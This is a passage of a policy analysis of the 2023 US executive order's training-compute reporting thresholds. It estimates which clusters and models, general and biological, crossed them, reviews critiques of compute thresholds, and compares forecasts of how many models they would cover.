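| Colossus, first phase (xAI) | 100,000 | 9.9 x 10^19 | 2.0 x 10^20 | At 8-bit only |
| Colossus, after doubling (xAI) | 200,000 | 2.0 x 10^20 | 4.0 x 10^20 | Probably, at either precision |
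| Llama 4 cluster (Meta) | Over 100,000 | Over 9.9 x 10^19 | Over 2.0 x 10^20 | At 8-bit; unclear at 16-bit |
| Goodyear, three buildings (Microsoft) | About 100,000 | 9.9 x 10^19 | 2.0 x 10^20 | At 8-bit, if it is one data centre |
| TPUv6e cluster (Google) | 100,000 | About 9 x 10^19 | About 1.8 x 10^20 | At 8-bit, if it is one data centre |
| Trainium2 cluster for Anthropic (Amazon) | About 400,000 | 2.5 x 10^20 | About 5 x 10^20 | Still under construction |

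The 8-bit speed in the table for Google's chips is for integer arithmetic, which the order counted. But developers seldom train with integer arithmetic, so Google could have argued that this wasn't capacity "for training AI". Amazon may have had to report its cluster before it was finished, because the reporting duty covered developing a cluster, but only if enough of the chips were going into one data centre.

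At 8-bit precision, two to five of these clusters qualified by January 2025, depending mostly on what counts as a single data centre. At 16-bit, Colossus may have been the only one. That could help explain why BIS's estimated range four months earlier started at zero, since none of the clusters in the table had clearly passed 10^20 at 16-bit by then. The White House said companies had reported large clusters capable of training powerful models, but it didn't say that the clusters met the threshold, so its statement doesn't show whether any of them qualified.

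### The threshold for biological models

For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, mainly DNA, RNA and protein sequences, the interim threshold was 10^23 operations. Such a model can learn to predict how a protein behaves or to design a new one, and the worry is that someone could use it to design a more dangerous virus or toxin. The order presumably set a lower threshold for these models because they need much less training computation than a chatbot.

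Reaching the biological threshold of 10^23 operations costs about $140,000 at $2 per H100-hour and 40 per cent utilisation, and takes about three days on a thousand H100s. Universities and small companies can afford that, so the threshold could apply to them as well as to the handful of firms that could train a general model with 10^26 FLOP.

At least three biological models had passed 10^23 FLOP by February 2025: ESM3, xTrimoPGLM and Evo 2. EvolutionaryScale, an American company, reported the compute for ESM3. The compute for the other two is estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (6ND). That gives about 6 × 10^23 FLOP for xTrimoPGLM, which has 100 billion parameters and was trained on about 1 trillion tokens, and about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP for Evo 2, which has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion tokens.

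| Model | Developer and country | Public release | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM | BioMap and Tsinghua University, China | July 2023 | 6 x 10^23 | 6 |
| ESM3 | EvolutionaryScale, United States | June 2024 | 1.07 x 10^24 | 11 |
| Evo 2 | Arc Institute with Nvidia and others, United States | February 2025 | 2.2 x 10^24 | 22 |

xTrimoPGLM appeared three months before Biden signed the order and came from China, so its developers had nothing to report to BIS. It does show that the threshold was already behind the largest biological models on the day it took effect. The general threshold, by contrast, was still well above GPT-4.

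ESM3 is the clearest case of an American model that crossed a threshold while the order was in force. EvolutionaryScale released it in June 2024, around the time GPT-4.5 could first have passed 10^26, and trained it with about eleven times the compute set by the order's biological threshold. Section 4.2(b) applied the interim thresholds to "any model", and the biological threshold would have had little purpose if specialised models were exempt. This counts against excluding ESM3 on the ground that the order requires a dual-use foundation model to be useful "across a wide range of contexts".

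Evo 2 came out 30 days after the revocation, but it almost certainly passed 10^23 FLOP before the order was revoked. It reached that total less than 5 per cent of the way through training, so to have crossed afterwards, its developers would have had to finish the rest of the training, test the model and write it up within a month. It is less clear whether the Arc Institute had to report it, because the order's reporting duty for models applied to "companies" and the institute is a non-profit research organisation. BIS's broader definition would have included the institute, but the rule containing it never took effect.

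BIS left biological models out of the quarterly reports it proposed in September 2024. It said it would cover them in a separate survey but gave no date.

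## Did the threshold capture the frontier, or was it set too high?

The 10^26 threshold captured the models trained with the most compute but mostly missed the most capable ones. The two largest known training runs of 2024, for Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, probably exceeded it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, which each led on tests that year, very probably did not.

The threshold was about right for detecting unusually large training runs, but too high by a factor of about three for finding the most capable models. Even a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have missed DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that came close to o1 in mathematics.

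### The largest training runs

Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 probably crossed the threshold. Among the other models that Epoch AI lists from before April 2025, the largest estimate is 5.0 x 10^25 FLOP, for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The hardware evidence puts GPT-4.5 at about 2.6 x 10^26. Any threshold between those figures would have separated the same two models from the others with estimates, so choosing a round number made no difference for these models. The gap came from a jump in hardware, from the 16,384 chips Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B to the 100,000 xAI had for Grok 3. Google's newer models have no estimates and may lie inside the gap.

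Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, note that regulators can set a threshold above, at or below the current frontier. They put the mid-2024 frontier between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, so the American threshold was above it and the European one was at it. They consider models above the frontier the most important to cover, because their abilities are the hardest to predict. By that standard the American threshold worked, since it covered no known model at first and then the first two models of a new scale.

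### The most capable models

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model has led for as long since. According to ProPakistani, a news site, Claude 3.5 Sonnet later gave Anthropic the lead. The remaining scores here come from Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models.

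| Model that led the index | Released | Score | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | 3.6 x 10^25 | No |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | No figure; probably below 10^25 | No |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | No figure; probably below 6.5 x 10^25 | Very probably not |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | No figure | Unknown |

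Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 both came out during o1's lead, which lasted a little over three months, and neither ended it. So when models above the threshold reached the public, the best model on the index was probably still below it. Another model, o1-mini, also briefly held the record, and Epoch AI thinks it took less than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold, because it is small.

The index measures general test performance. It doesn't show whether a model could help someone build a weapon, which was the concern behind the 2023 order.

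The pattern goes beyond these four models, since most state-of-the-art models released between GPT-4 and September 2025 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 as examples, but it has no compute figure for o3. It also cites Llama 4 Behemoth as exceeding three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating its rivals, although Epoch AI's own estimates put Behemoth at only about 2.5 times. The observation is best treated as rough, but most leading models could have reached 10^26 FLOP only if it were badly wrong.

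### Why capability grew without more training compute

Before reasoning models, developers typically spent 100 units of compute on pretraining for every one on post-training. At that ratio, tripling pretraining raises the total from 101 units to 301, while tripling post-training raises it only to 103. Epoch AI estimates that with the reinforcement-learning methods behind reasoning models, tripling post-training became at least as useful as tripling pretraining. A developer could therefore get the benefit of a much larger run while increasing its training compute by about 2 per cent.

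Reasoning models also do more computation when people use them, because they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A user can increase the computation further by asking for many answers and taking the most common one. None of this computation counted towards the threshold.

Since September 2024, the top score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. The best score among models without these reasoning methods has risen by only 6.

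Developers could have kept the two frontiers together by applying the new methods to their largest models. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI was short of time. Reinforcement learning needs a lot of experimentation, and each experiment is slower and more expensive on a large model. OpenAI was also short of chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that the company had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 but needed many of them to serve customers and run experiments. He also believes that OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than "Claude 3.6 Sonnet", a nickname for the October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

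Developers could not keep improving models through post-training indefinitely while adding little to total training compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1 per cent of pretraining compute would match it after eight months, and further growth would push up the total. The threshold might then have become a better guide to capability again.

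### The hard case: DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek made R1 from DeepSeek-V3, a base model that took about 4 x 10^24 FLOP. Its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), first describes an experimental version called R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from the base by reinforcement learning alone:

1. For each question, the model writes 16 answers.
2. A program gives each answer a reward for being correct and for following the required format. It checks mathematics against the known result and code against test cases.
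3. The software compares each answer with the other 15. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Nobody showed the model how to reason, but during training its answers grew longer and it began to check its work and try other approaches. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 per cent to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the score to 86.7 per cent with no further training.

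The paper's settings limit how much compute this could have taken. DeepSeek ran 10,400 training steps with 512 answers in each, and it capped answers at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 after that. If every answer had reached the cap, the model would have generated about 210 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token. Generating a token and training on it takes eight operations per parameter, so the total would be about 6 x 10^22 FLOP, less than 2 per cent of the base model's training compute. This estimate leaves out comparing tokens within long answers, which might double the figure, but the total would still be small.

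DeepSeek then built R1 itself, adding written examples and further rounds of reinforcement learning to make the answers more readable. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the same competition, and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that it performed about as well as o1 on many reasoning and mathematics tests. Epoch AI estimates that the May 2025 version of R1 took 4.0 x 10^24 FLOP to train, or 4 per cent of the threshold, and labels the estimate Confident. That label allows for an error of up to a factor of three, which would raise the total to only 1.2 x 10^25 FLOP.

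As a Chinese company, DeepSeek had no duty to report R1. But an American company could have used the same method, and BIS would have had no reason to ask about the resulting model.

R1 is weaker evidence than it first appears, though. Its best results were in subjects where a program can check the answer, and DeepSeek admitted that R1-Zero was limited at writing and general questions. R1 also came after o1, so if a threshold had covered o1, the government would have heard about this level of ability before DeepSeek reproduced it.

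The evidence from later models is stronger. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scores 146.6 on the index with an estimated 4.2 x 10^24 FLOP of training compute. Grok 4, released five months earlier, scores 147.1 with about 5.0 x 10^26 FLOP. The scores are the same within the margin of error, but by these estimates Grok 4 used about 120 times as much compute. Grok 4's compute figure is speculative, but no plausible correction would close that gap.

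Models trained with little compute have still tended to trail the leading models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026 and trained with 9.7 x 10^24 FLOP, scored 149.7 points, about the same as GPT-5's score from the previous August. GPT-5.5 Pro, released a day earlier than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 161.3. A threshold can miss trailing models and still be useful if it covers the leading ones, but Epoch AI gives no compute figure for GPT-5.5 Pro.

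### Would a lower threshold have worked better?

Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP can be used to test other thresholds. Seven of its 33 entries had not been released by the end of March 2025: Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Behemoth, Pangu Ultra, GPT-4.1, o3 and Veo 3. That leaves 26 models, 21 of them with a compute figure.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Models covered, central count | Developers | Plausible range of models |
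|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 26 | 11, of which 7 American | 24 to 48 |
| 5 x 10^25 | 2, or 3 with Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 2 or 3, all American | 2 to 12 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 2, both American | 1 to 4 |

The count at 10^25 could be slightly lower, because Inflection AI's two models are exactly at that threshold. It could also be much higher, because Epoch AI names another 22 models that it believes are below 10^25 but can't confidently rule out, though some of those came out after March 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives similar totals for April 2025, with about 30 public models above 10^25 and two above 10^26, but these come from Epoch AI, so they aren't independent confirmation.

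The count at 10^26 FLOP includes GPT-4.5 because of the hardware evidence. If the count used only the figures in Epoch AI's list, it would include only Grok 3. The upper end of the count also includes Gemini 2.0 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The count of models above the middle threshold, 5 x 10^25 FLOP, is the least certain. Only GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 have estimates above it, and Gemini 1.0 Ultra's estimate is exactly on it. Four more models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GLM-4-Plus) have rough estimates that fall short by a factor of about 1.5 or less. Three of those four estimates were imputed from benchmarks, a method that is often off by more than that. Another five models (o1, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sora and Veo 2) have no estimate. Counting all of these gives 12 models from five developers, and larger errors could add a few more. Llama 3.1 405B is about as close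 to the threshold as GPT-4o, but it would stay below because its estimate is based on the model size and training data that Meta published.

On central estimates, halving the threshold would have added at most one model, from 2023. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would still have fallen below it, and o1 probably would have too. To cover them, the drafters would have needed a threshold of about 3 x 10^25. That would have covered eight of the models with compute figures, from five American developers and one Chinese one. This is a manageable number for a reporting rule, and the government would have received reports on nearly every leading model of 2024. The lower threshold would still have missed o1-mini and R1.

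### Is compute a good enough first filter?

Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is a crude measure of risk. More compute generally lowers a model's prediction error, models with lower error tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose greater risk, but each link is imperfect. They defend compute thresholds as a first filter because compute is easy to estimate early and to check. Models above the threshold should then be properly tested, and the results should determine which safeguards they need. A crude measure is acceptable at the first stage if the duty it triggers is light, and the 2023 order required only reports.

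*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too unstable to base a threshold on. Small models can beat much larger ones, as Llama 3 8B easily did with Falcon 180B and Aya 23 8B did with BLOOM 176B. Better data and training methods explain much of this. Some known harms, such as toxic output and leaks of private training data, also appear in models trained with far less than 10^26 FLOP, and Hooker warned that a threshold set too high would become "decorative".

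Her examples compare models by number of parameters rather than by training compute. Meta trained its 8B models on a very large amount of text for their size, so the gap in training compute was much smaller than the gap in parameters. Heim and Koessler reply that her essay neglects the purpose of a filter, and that most rules on AI, including those on privacy and bias, shouldn't depend on compute at all.

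Events have supported each side on a different point. Two runs probably crossed the threshold within months of Hooker's essay, so it did come to cover actual models. But she had also warned, before o1 existed, that computation at the time of use could change a model's risks without appearing in its training total. Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, and thought post-training was unlikely to let models "leapfrog" others with orders of magnitude more pretraining. Epoch AI's estimate, however, suggests a tenfold saving in compute within a few months.

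They estimated that post-training methods known in 2024 gave gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute, and suggested that regulators could allow a margin of about a factor of ten for future improvements. Applying that margin would have helped, by lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, the level the EU chose.

### Should the threshold have moved?

Hooker proposes replacing the fixed threshold with a percentile of the models released each year, and combining compute with other measures in a risk index. Kumar and Manning examine a similar idea, setting the threshold at a fraction of the compute used in the largest training run so far, such as a tenth.

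Before February 2025, the largest publicly known run was Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, so by Epoch AI's figures the threshold under the second idea would have been 5 x 10^24 FLOP. Grok 3's release would have raised it to 4.6 x 10^25. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and probably o1, would then have fallen below it while they were still among the best models available. A threshold of this kind closely follows the largest training runs, so it can miss the most capable models when they were trained with less compute.

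The government never moved the threshold. The law firm Steptoe notes in *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* that BIS expected to update the technical details as the technology changed. Heim and Koessler wanted a review at least every couple of months.

More efficient training would also have made it hard to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. It lets a developer reach a given ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But it also brings smaller companies within reach of any given threshold, and regulators may want to raise it so that those companies don't have to report.

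### Testing performance instead

When BIS asked for comments on its proposed rule, the Center for Data Innovation (2024), part of a Washington think tank, agreed that the government would benefit from more information about the AI industry. But it objected to choosing models by compute because this could miss strong models that needed little compute. It wanted performance-based thresholds that would change as AI improved, and noted that the government's AI Safety Institute already recommended assessing risk through capabilities. It cited Hooker's essay for the claim that compute is a poor measure, so its comment isn't independent evidence for that claim.

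The centre also worried that open-source projects could find it hard to tell BIS who owned and possessed a model's weights when volunteers in several countries had built it together. This is a fair objection to BIS's planned questions, but few such projects could afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

The main difficulty with performance thresholds is that nobody can test a model before it exists, and BIS wanted to hear about training runs up to six months in advance. A performance test could have identified o1 only after OpenAI had trained it, too late to give BIS notice of the run. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the proposed rule because it would give BIS visibility, including into whether companies had tested their models before release.

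Another objection to dropping compute thresholds is cost. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that without them, every new model would need expensive tests for dangerous abilities, which large companies could afford but startups could not. This assumes a regulator would require the full tests from everyone. Cheap public benchmarks could also be used to pick which models need full testing, though only after training.

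### The case for sparing existing models

Transformer also makes the clearest case for a deliberately high threshold, arguing that the aim is to catch dangers that current models don't yet pose. GPT-4 had been in use for more than a year without giving amateurs meaningful help with biological weapons, so there was little point in making companies test similar models again. Transformer argues that a regulator should set the threshold above GPT-4's compute and below the amount expected for GPT-5, test any model that crosses it, and raise the threshold if the tests find nothing alarming.

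The plan is weak because it assumes that the next step in ability would come with the next step in compute. GPT-5 used an estimated 6.6 x 10^25 FLOP, so a 10^26 threshold set according to this plan would probably have missed the model it was meant to cover.

Transformer anticipated the problem after o1 appeared. It suggested counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or inference. Its other suggestion, which it called "a bit of a fudge", was to extend the rule to any model with abilities similar to those above the threshold, as versions of California's SB 1047 did. Only counting inference or adding the similar-abilities clause would have made much difference in 2024, because reinforcement learning still added so little to the total. The clause would also have needed a model above the threshold for comparison, and no public model was above 10^26 until February 2025.

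The high threshold still had supporters. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10^26 as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny and stresses that rules shouldn't slow low-risk training runs. Other lawmakers copied the number, which shows that it was convenient but doesn't show that it was well placed. California legislators narrowed a later bill, SB 53, to meet opponents' concerns. One of the changes listed by the California State Assembly was to exclude models below the compute threshold. Anthropic endorsed the bill and called 10^26 an "acceptable starting point", but added that it might miss some powerful models.

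### Criticism since reasoning models

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends against thresholds based on training compute alone, though it accepts that compute has practical advantages. It objects that different kinds of model need very different amounts of compute, that efficiency gains quickly make any number out of date, and that training compute doesn't measure how widely people will use a model. It adds that the shift towards using more compute when a model runs makes these problems worse.

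Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, centres his criticism on that shift. He notes that neither the American nor the European threshold covers compute at use, and suggests that an ability that would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 in a system that reasons at length or samples many answers. He doesn't derive the hundredfold figure, so it is best taken as an illustration. The gap between DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4 is about that size, but better training methods probably account for part of it.

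Ansari still considers training thresholds useful as a first screen, and wants separate rules for models in use. Adding training compute to the compute used to run a model wouldn't work well, because the second amount varies with how the model is used. R1-Zero's score depended on whether someone asked it for one answer or 16. DeepSeek published R1's weights, so anyone with enough chips can choose how many answers to generate without DeepSeek or a regulator knowing.

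## How quickly would the threshold have covered more models and developers?

If the threshold had stayed in force, it would probably have covered about ten models by the start of 2026 and more than 200 by 2030, according to the main public forecast. Public estimates give only three or four by the start of 2026, but that is a minimum because developers now disclose very little about their training runs. The number of developers covered would have grown more slowly, since most large developers train several models.

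### From GPT-4 to the threshold

The threshold was about 4.8 times GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, still gives a growth rate of fivefold a year for the training compute of frontier language models. At that rate, compute grows 4.8-fold in log(4.8) / log(5) = 0.97 years. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so a model above the threshold should have appeared in about March 2024. The first was Grok 3 in February 2025, 23 months after GPT-4.

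Using a lower growth rate doesn't fully explain the delay:

| Assumed growth per year | Where the rate comes from | GPT-4 to 10^26 | 10^26 to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 times | Top of Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval | 10 months | 15 months |
| 5 times | Epoch AI's central estimate | 12 months | 17 months |
| 4 times | Bottom of Epoch AI's interval | 14 months | 20 months |
| 3.5 times | A line through twelve models, 2012 to 2026 | 15 months | 22 months |
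| 2.5 times | An assumption in a 2026 scenario | 20 months | 30 months |

The interval comes from a research summary by Epoch AI. The rate of 3.5 comes from *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper on the energy and computing power available to civilisation. The paper's last data point is an assumed 3 x 10^26 FLOP for a frontier run in 2026. That is less than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3, so the rate may be too low. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) assumes the rate of 2.5 for a set of economic scenarios.

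The delay makes more sense if training compute grows in jumps. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, released in December 2023, used about 2.4 times as much compute as GPT-4, and no model released in the next 14 months has a higher estimate. Grok 3 then used about 22 times as much as GPT-4, which is almost exactly fivefold growth a year over the 23 months between them. The trend therefore matches Grok 3's compute but put the threshold crossing eleven months too early. Starting from GPT-4 also makes the predicted date too early, because GPT-4 was ahead of its rivals at release and Epoch AI's trend follows the five largest models.

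Training compute may also grow more slowly once training runs stop getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training times have grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, which accounts for part of the growth in compute. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends developers would reach that limit in about 2027. Compute would then grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers made up the difference with more chips.

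### Epoch AI's forecast

In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast how many notable models would exceed various compute thresholds. Notable models include those that are highly cited, widely used or state of the art. The forecast counts only models with their own new training run above the threshold, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1, for example, count as one model.

The forecast has six inputs: investment in the largest training run, chip performance per dollar, the length of the run, the number of notable models a year, the number near the frontier, and the usual spread of compute across models. Epoch AI combined them as follows:

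1. It projected the compute of each year's largest run by multiplying investment by chip performance per dollar and by training time. In early 2025, the largest cluster cost about $3 billion and a frontier run lasted about 100 days. Investment was growing threefold a year, performance per dollar 1.3-fold and training time 1.13-fold, which together give 4.4-fold growth. Epoch AI's own figure for the trend is 4.6.
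2. It looked at how models from 2010 to 2024 compared with the largest run of their time. Each year had a few models near the top and many far below.
3. It adjusted this distribution to give the expected number of models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute.
4. It projected the total number of notable models released each year, drew a compute figure for each one from the distribution, and counted how many were above the threshold.

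Epoch AI ran this calculation for three scenarios. The median scenario mostly continues past trends. In the conservative one, investment levels off after developers finish the clusters already under construction. In the aggressive one, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy and many developers train models near the frontier.

| Assumption or result | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
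|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, near the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| Models above 10^26 by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The median scenario also gives 10 models by the start of 2026 and 80 by 2028. These are running totals, so a model still counts after its developer withdraws it.

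Epoch AI cut the largest cluster in its median scenario from about $300 billion to $200 billion because the power demand for 2030 looked unrealistic at the higher investment. Even after the cut, training notable models would take around 50 gigawatts, about half the power Epoch AI expected to be available for AI worldwide. The aggressive scenario would take 700 gigawatts, which Epoch AI called plausible but unlikely.

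In the first years, the count depends heavily on how many developers train models close to the size of the largest run, because only those models can reach 10^26 FLOP. By about 2028, the largest runs are far above the threshold even in the conservative scenario, so the count depends more on how many models developers release in total. Slower growth in the largest runs would therefore reduce the 2030 count much less than one might expect.

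The counts also depend on an uncertain assumption about how compute is spread across models. When Epoch AI replaced the long-run distribution with distributions from two unusual years, the counts changed by up to a factor of two.

Epoch AI tested the method by applying a simpler version of it to data up to 2022 and predicting the number of new models in 2024. The predictions were off by an average of five models across the four highest thresholds tested, and by 8.5 when the data stopped at 2019. An error of five is small for a forecast of 235 models, but it is half of the forecast of 10 for the start of 2026.

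The later counts probably understate how many models would cross the threshold, because they include only notable ones. In 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were likely above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 met its standard for notability. By 2030, in the median scenario, the largest runs would be over a thousand times the size of the threshold, and many models above 10^26 FLOP would be too ordinary to count as notable. A regulator might have had to deal with twice as many models as Epoch AI predicted, or more.

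### A forecast based on the supply of computing power

Kumar and Manning published a forecast a month earlier. They started from the total computing power available for AI and worked out how many models it could train:

1. They assumed that the total grows 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one.
2. They assigned 40 per cent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models, experiments and other uses.
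3. They assumed that each year's largest run takes between about 5 and 50 per cent of the training compute.
4. They divided the training compute into bands by model size. In recent years, about 90 per cent of it went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.
5. They filled each band with randomly chosen models until its compute ran out, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times.

Their median for the end of 2028 is 81 models above 10^26 FLOP, with a 90 per cent interval of 45 to 148. This looks almost identical to Epoch AI's figure of 80 "by 2028", but the two dates are a year apart. Kumar and Manning give totals for the end of each year, while Epoch AI gives them for the start. Here are the forecasts with the dates lined up:

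| Date | Epoch AI, median | Epoch AI, range of scenarios | Kumar and Manning, median | Kumar and Manning, 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | 10 | Not stated | 7 | 3 to 11 |
| Start of 2027 | 30 | 10 to 80 | 24 | 12 to 38 |
| Start of 2028 | 80 | Not stated | 47 | 27 to 81 |
| Start of 2029 | Not stated | Not stated | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Start of 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 | Not forecast | Not forecast |

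The forecasts are close until 2027, then diverge. Much of the gap probably comes from different growth rates. Under Kumar and Manning's assumptions, compute for training released models grows about 52-fold between 2024 and 2027, partly because they assume a smaller share of compute goes to training in 2027. A run growing 4.6-fold annually grows about 97-fold over the same three years.

The methods also treat a shortage of chips differently. In Kumar and Manning's simulation, each large model uses up part of a fixed supply, so fewer models can follow it. Epoch AI set the number of models separately and checked only afterwards that there would be enough power and chips.

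Early agreement between the forecasts doesn't strongly confirm either one, since both use Epoch AI's database of notable models. Kumar and Manning report that their intervals contained every count they checked from 2020 to 2023, but they had fitted the simulation to data from 2017 to 2023, so the check shows only that it can reproduce years it was fitted to.

A threshold that rose with the largest training run would have covered a much steadier number of models each year. Kumar and Manning's median estimate is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028 if the threshold covered every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. A fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover about 7 new models in 2025 and 34 in 2028.

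### What developers have released since March 2025

These are the main compute estimates for models released after the early-2025 count:

| Model | Released | Estimate (FLOP) | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 1.5 x 10^26, speculative | Uncertain |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 5.0 x 10^25, speculative | Probably not |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | About 5 x 10^26 | Probably |
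| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 x 10^25 | Probably not |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 x 10^24 | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 x 10^24 | No |

Claude Opus 4 could be on either side of the threshold. Epoch AI reasoned that it was larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and that Anthropic had almost certainly used more compute to train it. It therefore estimated a range of 5 x 10^25 to 2 x 10^26 FLOP. This is half to double the threshold, so the range alone doesn't favour either side. Epoch AI's central estimate is higher because Opus 4 might be comparable in scale to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3.

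The evidence that Grok 4 crossed the threshold is much stronger. Epoch AI estimates that training took 246 million H100-hours, based on what it knew about Grok 3 and how much xAI had scaled up. At 40 per cent utilisation and 16-bit precision, this gives 3.5 x 10^26 FLOP. The published figure of 5 x 10^26 would require 57 per cent utilisation at 16-bit precision, which is high, or 28 per cent at 8-bit. If Epoch AI had overestimated the chip time by a factor of three, the total at 40 per cent utilisation and 16-bit precision would still exceed the threshold, at 1.2 x 10^26 FLOP.

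It is less clear whether Grok 4 adds a model to the count. If the 3-trillion-parameter model that Musk mentioned is a shared pretrained base for Grok 3 and Grok 4, Epoch AI's forecast would count them as one model, as it does DeepSeek-V3 and R1. The 2023 order's threshold applied to "any model", so it could count them as two. According to Epoch AI, guidelines for the EU's AI Act treat a modified model as distinct if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute.

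By the start of 2026, three released models had probably crossed the threshold: GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Grok 4. Claude Opus 4 may be a fourth. Several other 2025 models, including o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no compute figure.

A count of three or four is well below Epoch AI's median of 10, but within Kumar and Manning's interval of 3 to 11. It is also similar to the early count for the 10^25 threshold. GPT-4 was probably the first model to pass 10^25, and Kumar and Manning count four models above that level by the end of 2023, nine months after its release. They cite a count of 24 for the end of 2024. So a small number of known models in the first year doesn't show that the forecasts for 2027 are too high.

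In July 2024, Epoch AI's staff also guessed how many models would pass 10^26 by 2026. Each gave a number that they thought the count had only a one-in-ten chance of exceeding, and the average was 25. Far fewer models are publicly known to have passed the threshold.

### Has growth stopped, or only disclosure?

Public compute estimates for closed models released in 2026 are scarce, so the forecasts can only be partly tested. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP has none from 2026, so it leaves out GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release that September. The list also omits Grok 4 and GPT-5, although Epoch AI has published estimates for both elsewhere. Epoch AI reports "limited data for closed frontier models beyond early 2025" in a footnote to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), its May analysis of computing capacity.

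The largest known training run has barely grown since Grok 3. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest, at about 5 x 10^26 FLOP. If training compute had continued to increase fivefold a year after Grok 3, the largest run would have reached almost 6 x 10^27 FLOP by then, more than ten times as much.

Some of this probably reflects a real pause. Josh You, the Epoch AI analyst, told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips. In 2025, that would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which he thought "would be pretty irresponsible". Reasoning models gave developers a cheaper option. He didn't expect a new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027.

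Some people believe xAI has already completed a run of that size. Transformer calls the claim dubious because other estimates put the run closer to 10^26.

The pause may not have lasted. In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5, as post-training grew to a large share of the total. Developers were also still building data centres, so each had more chips relative to the size of its training runs. If the prediction was right, OpenAI now has a second released model above the threshold that doesn't appear in the public counts.

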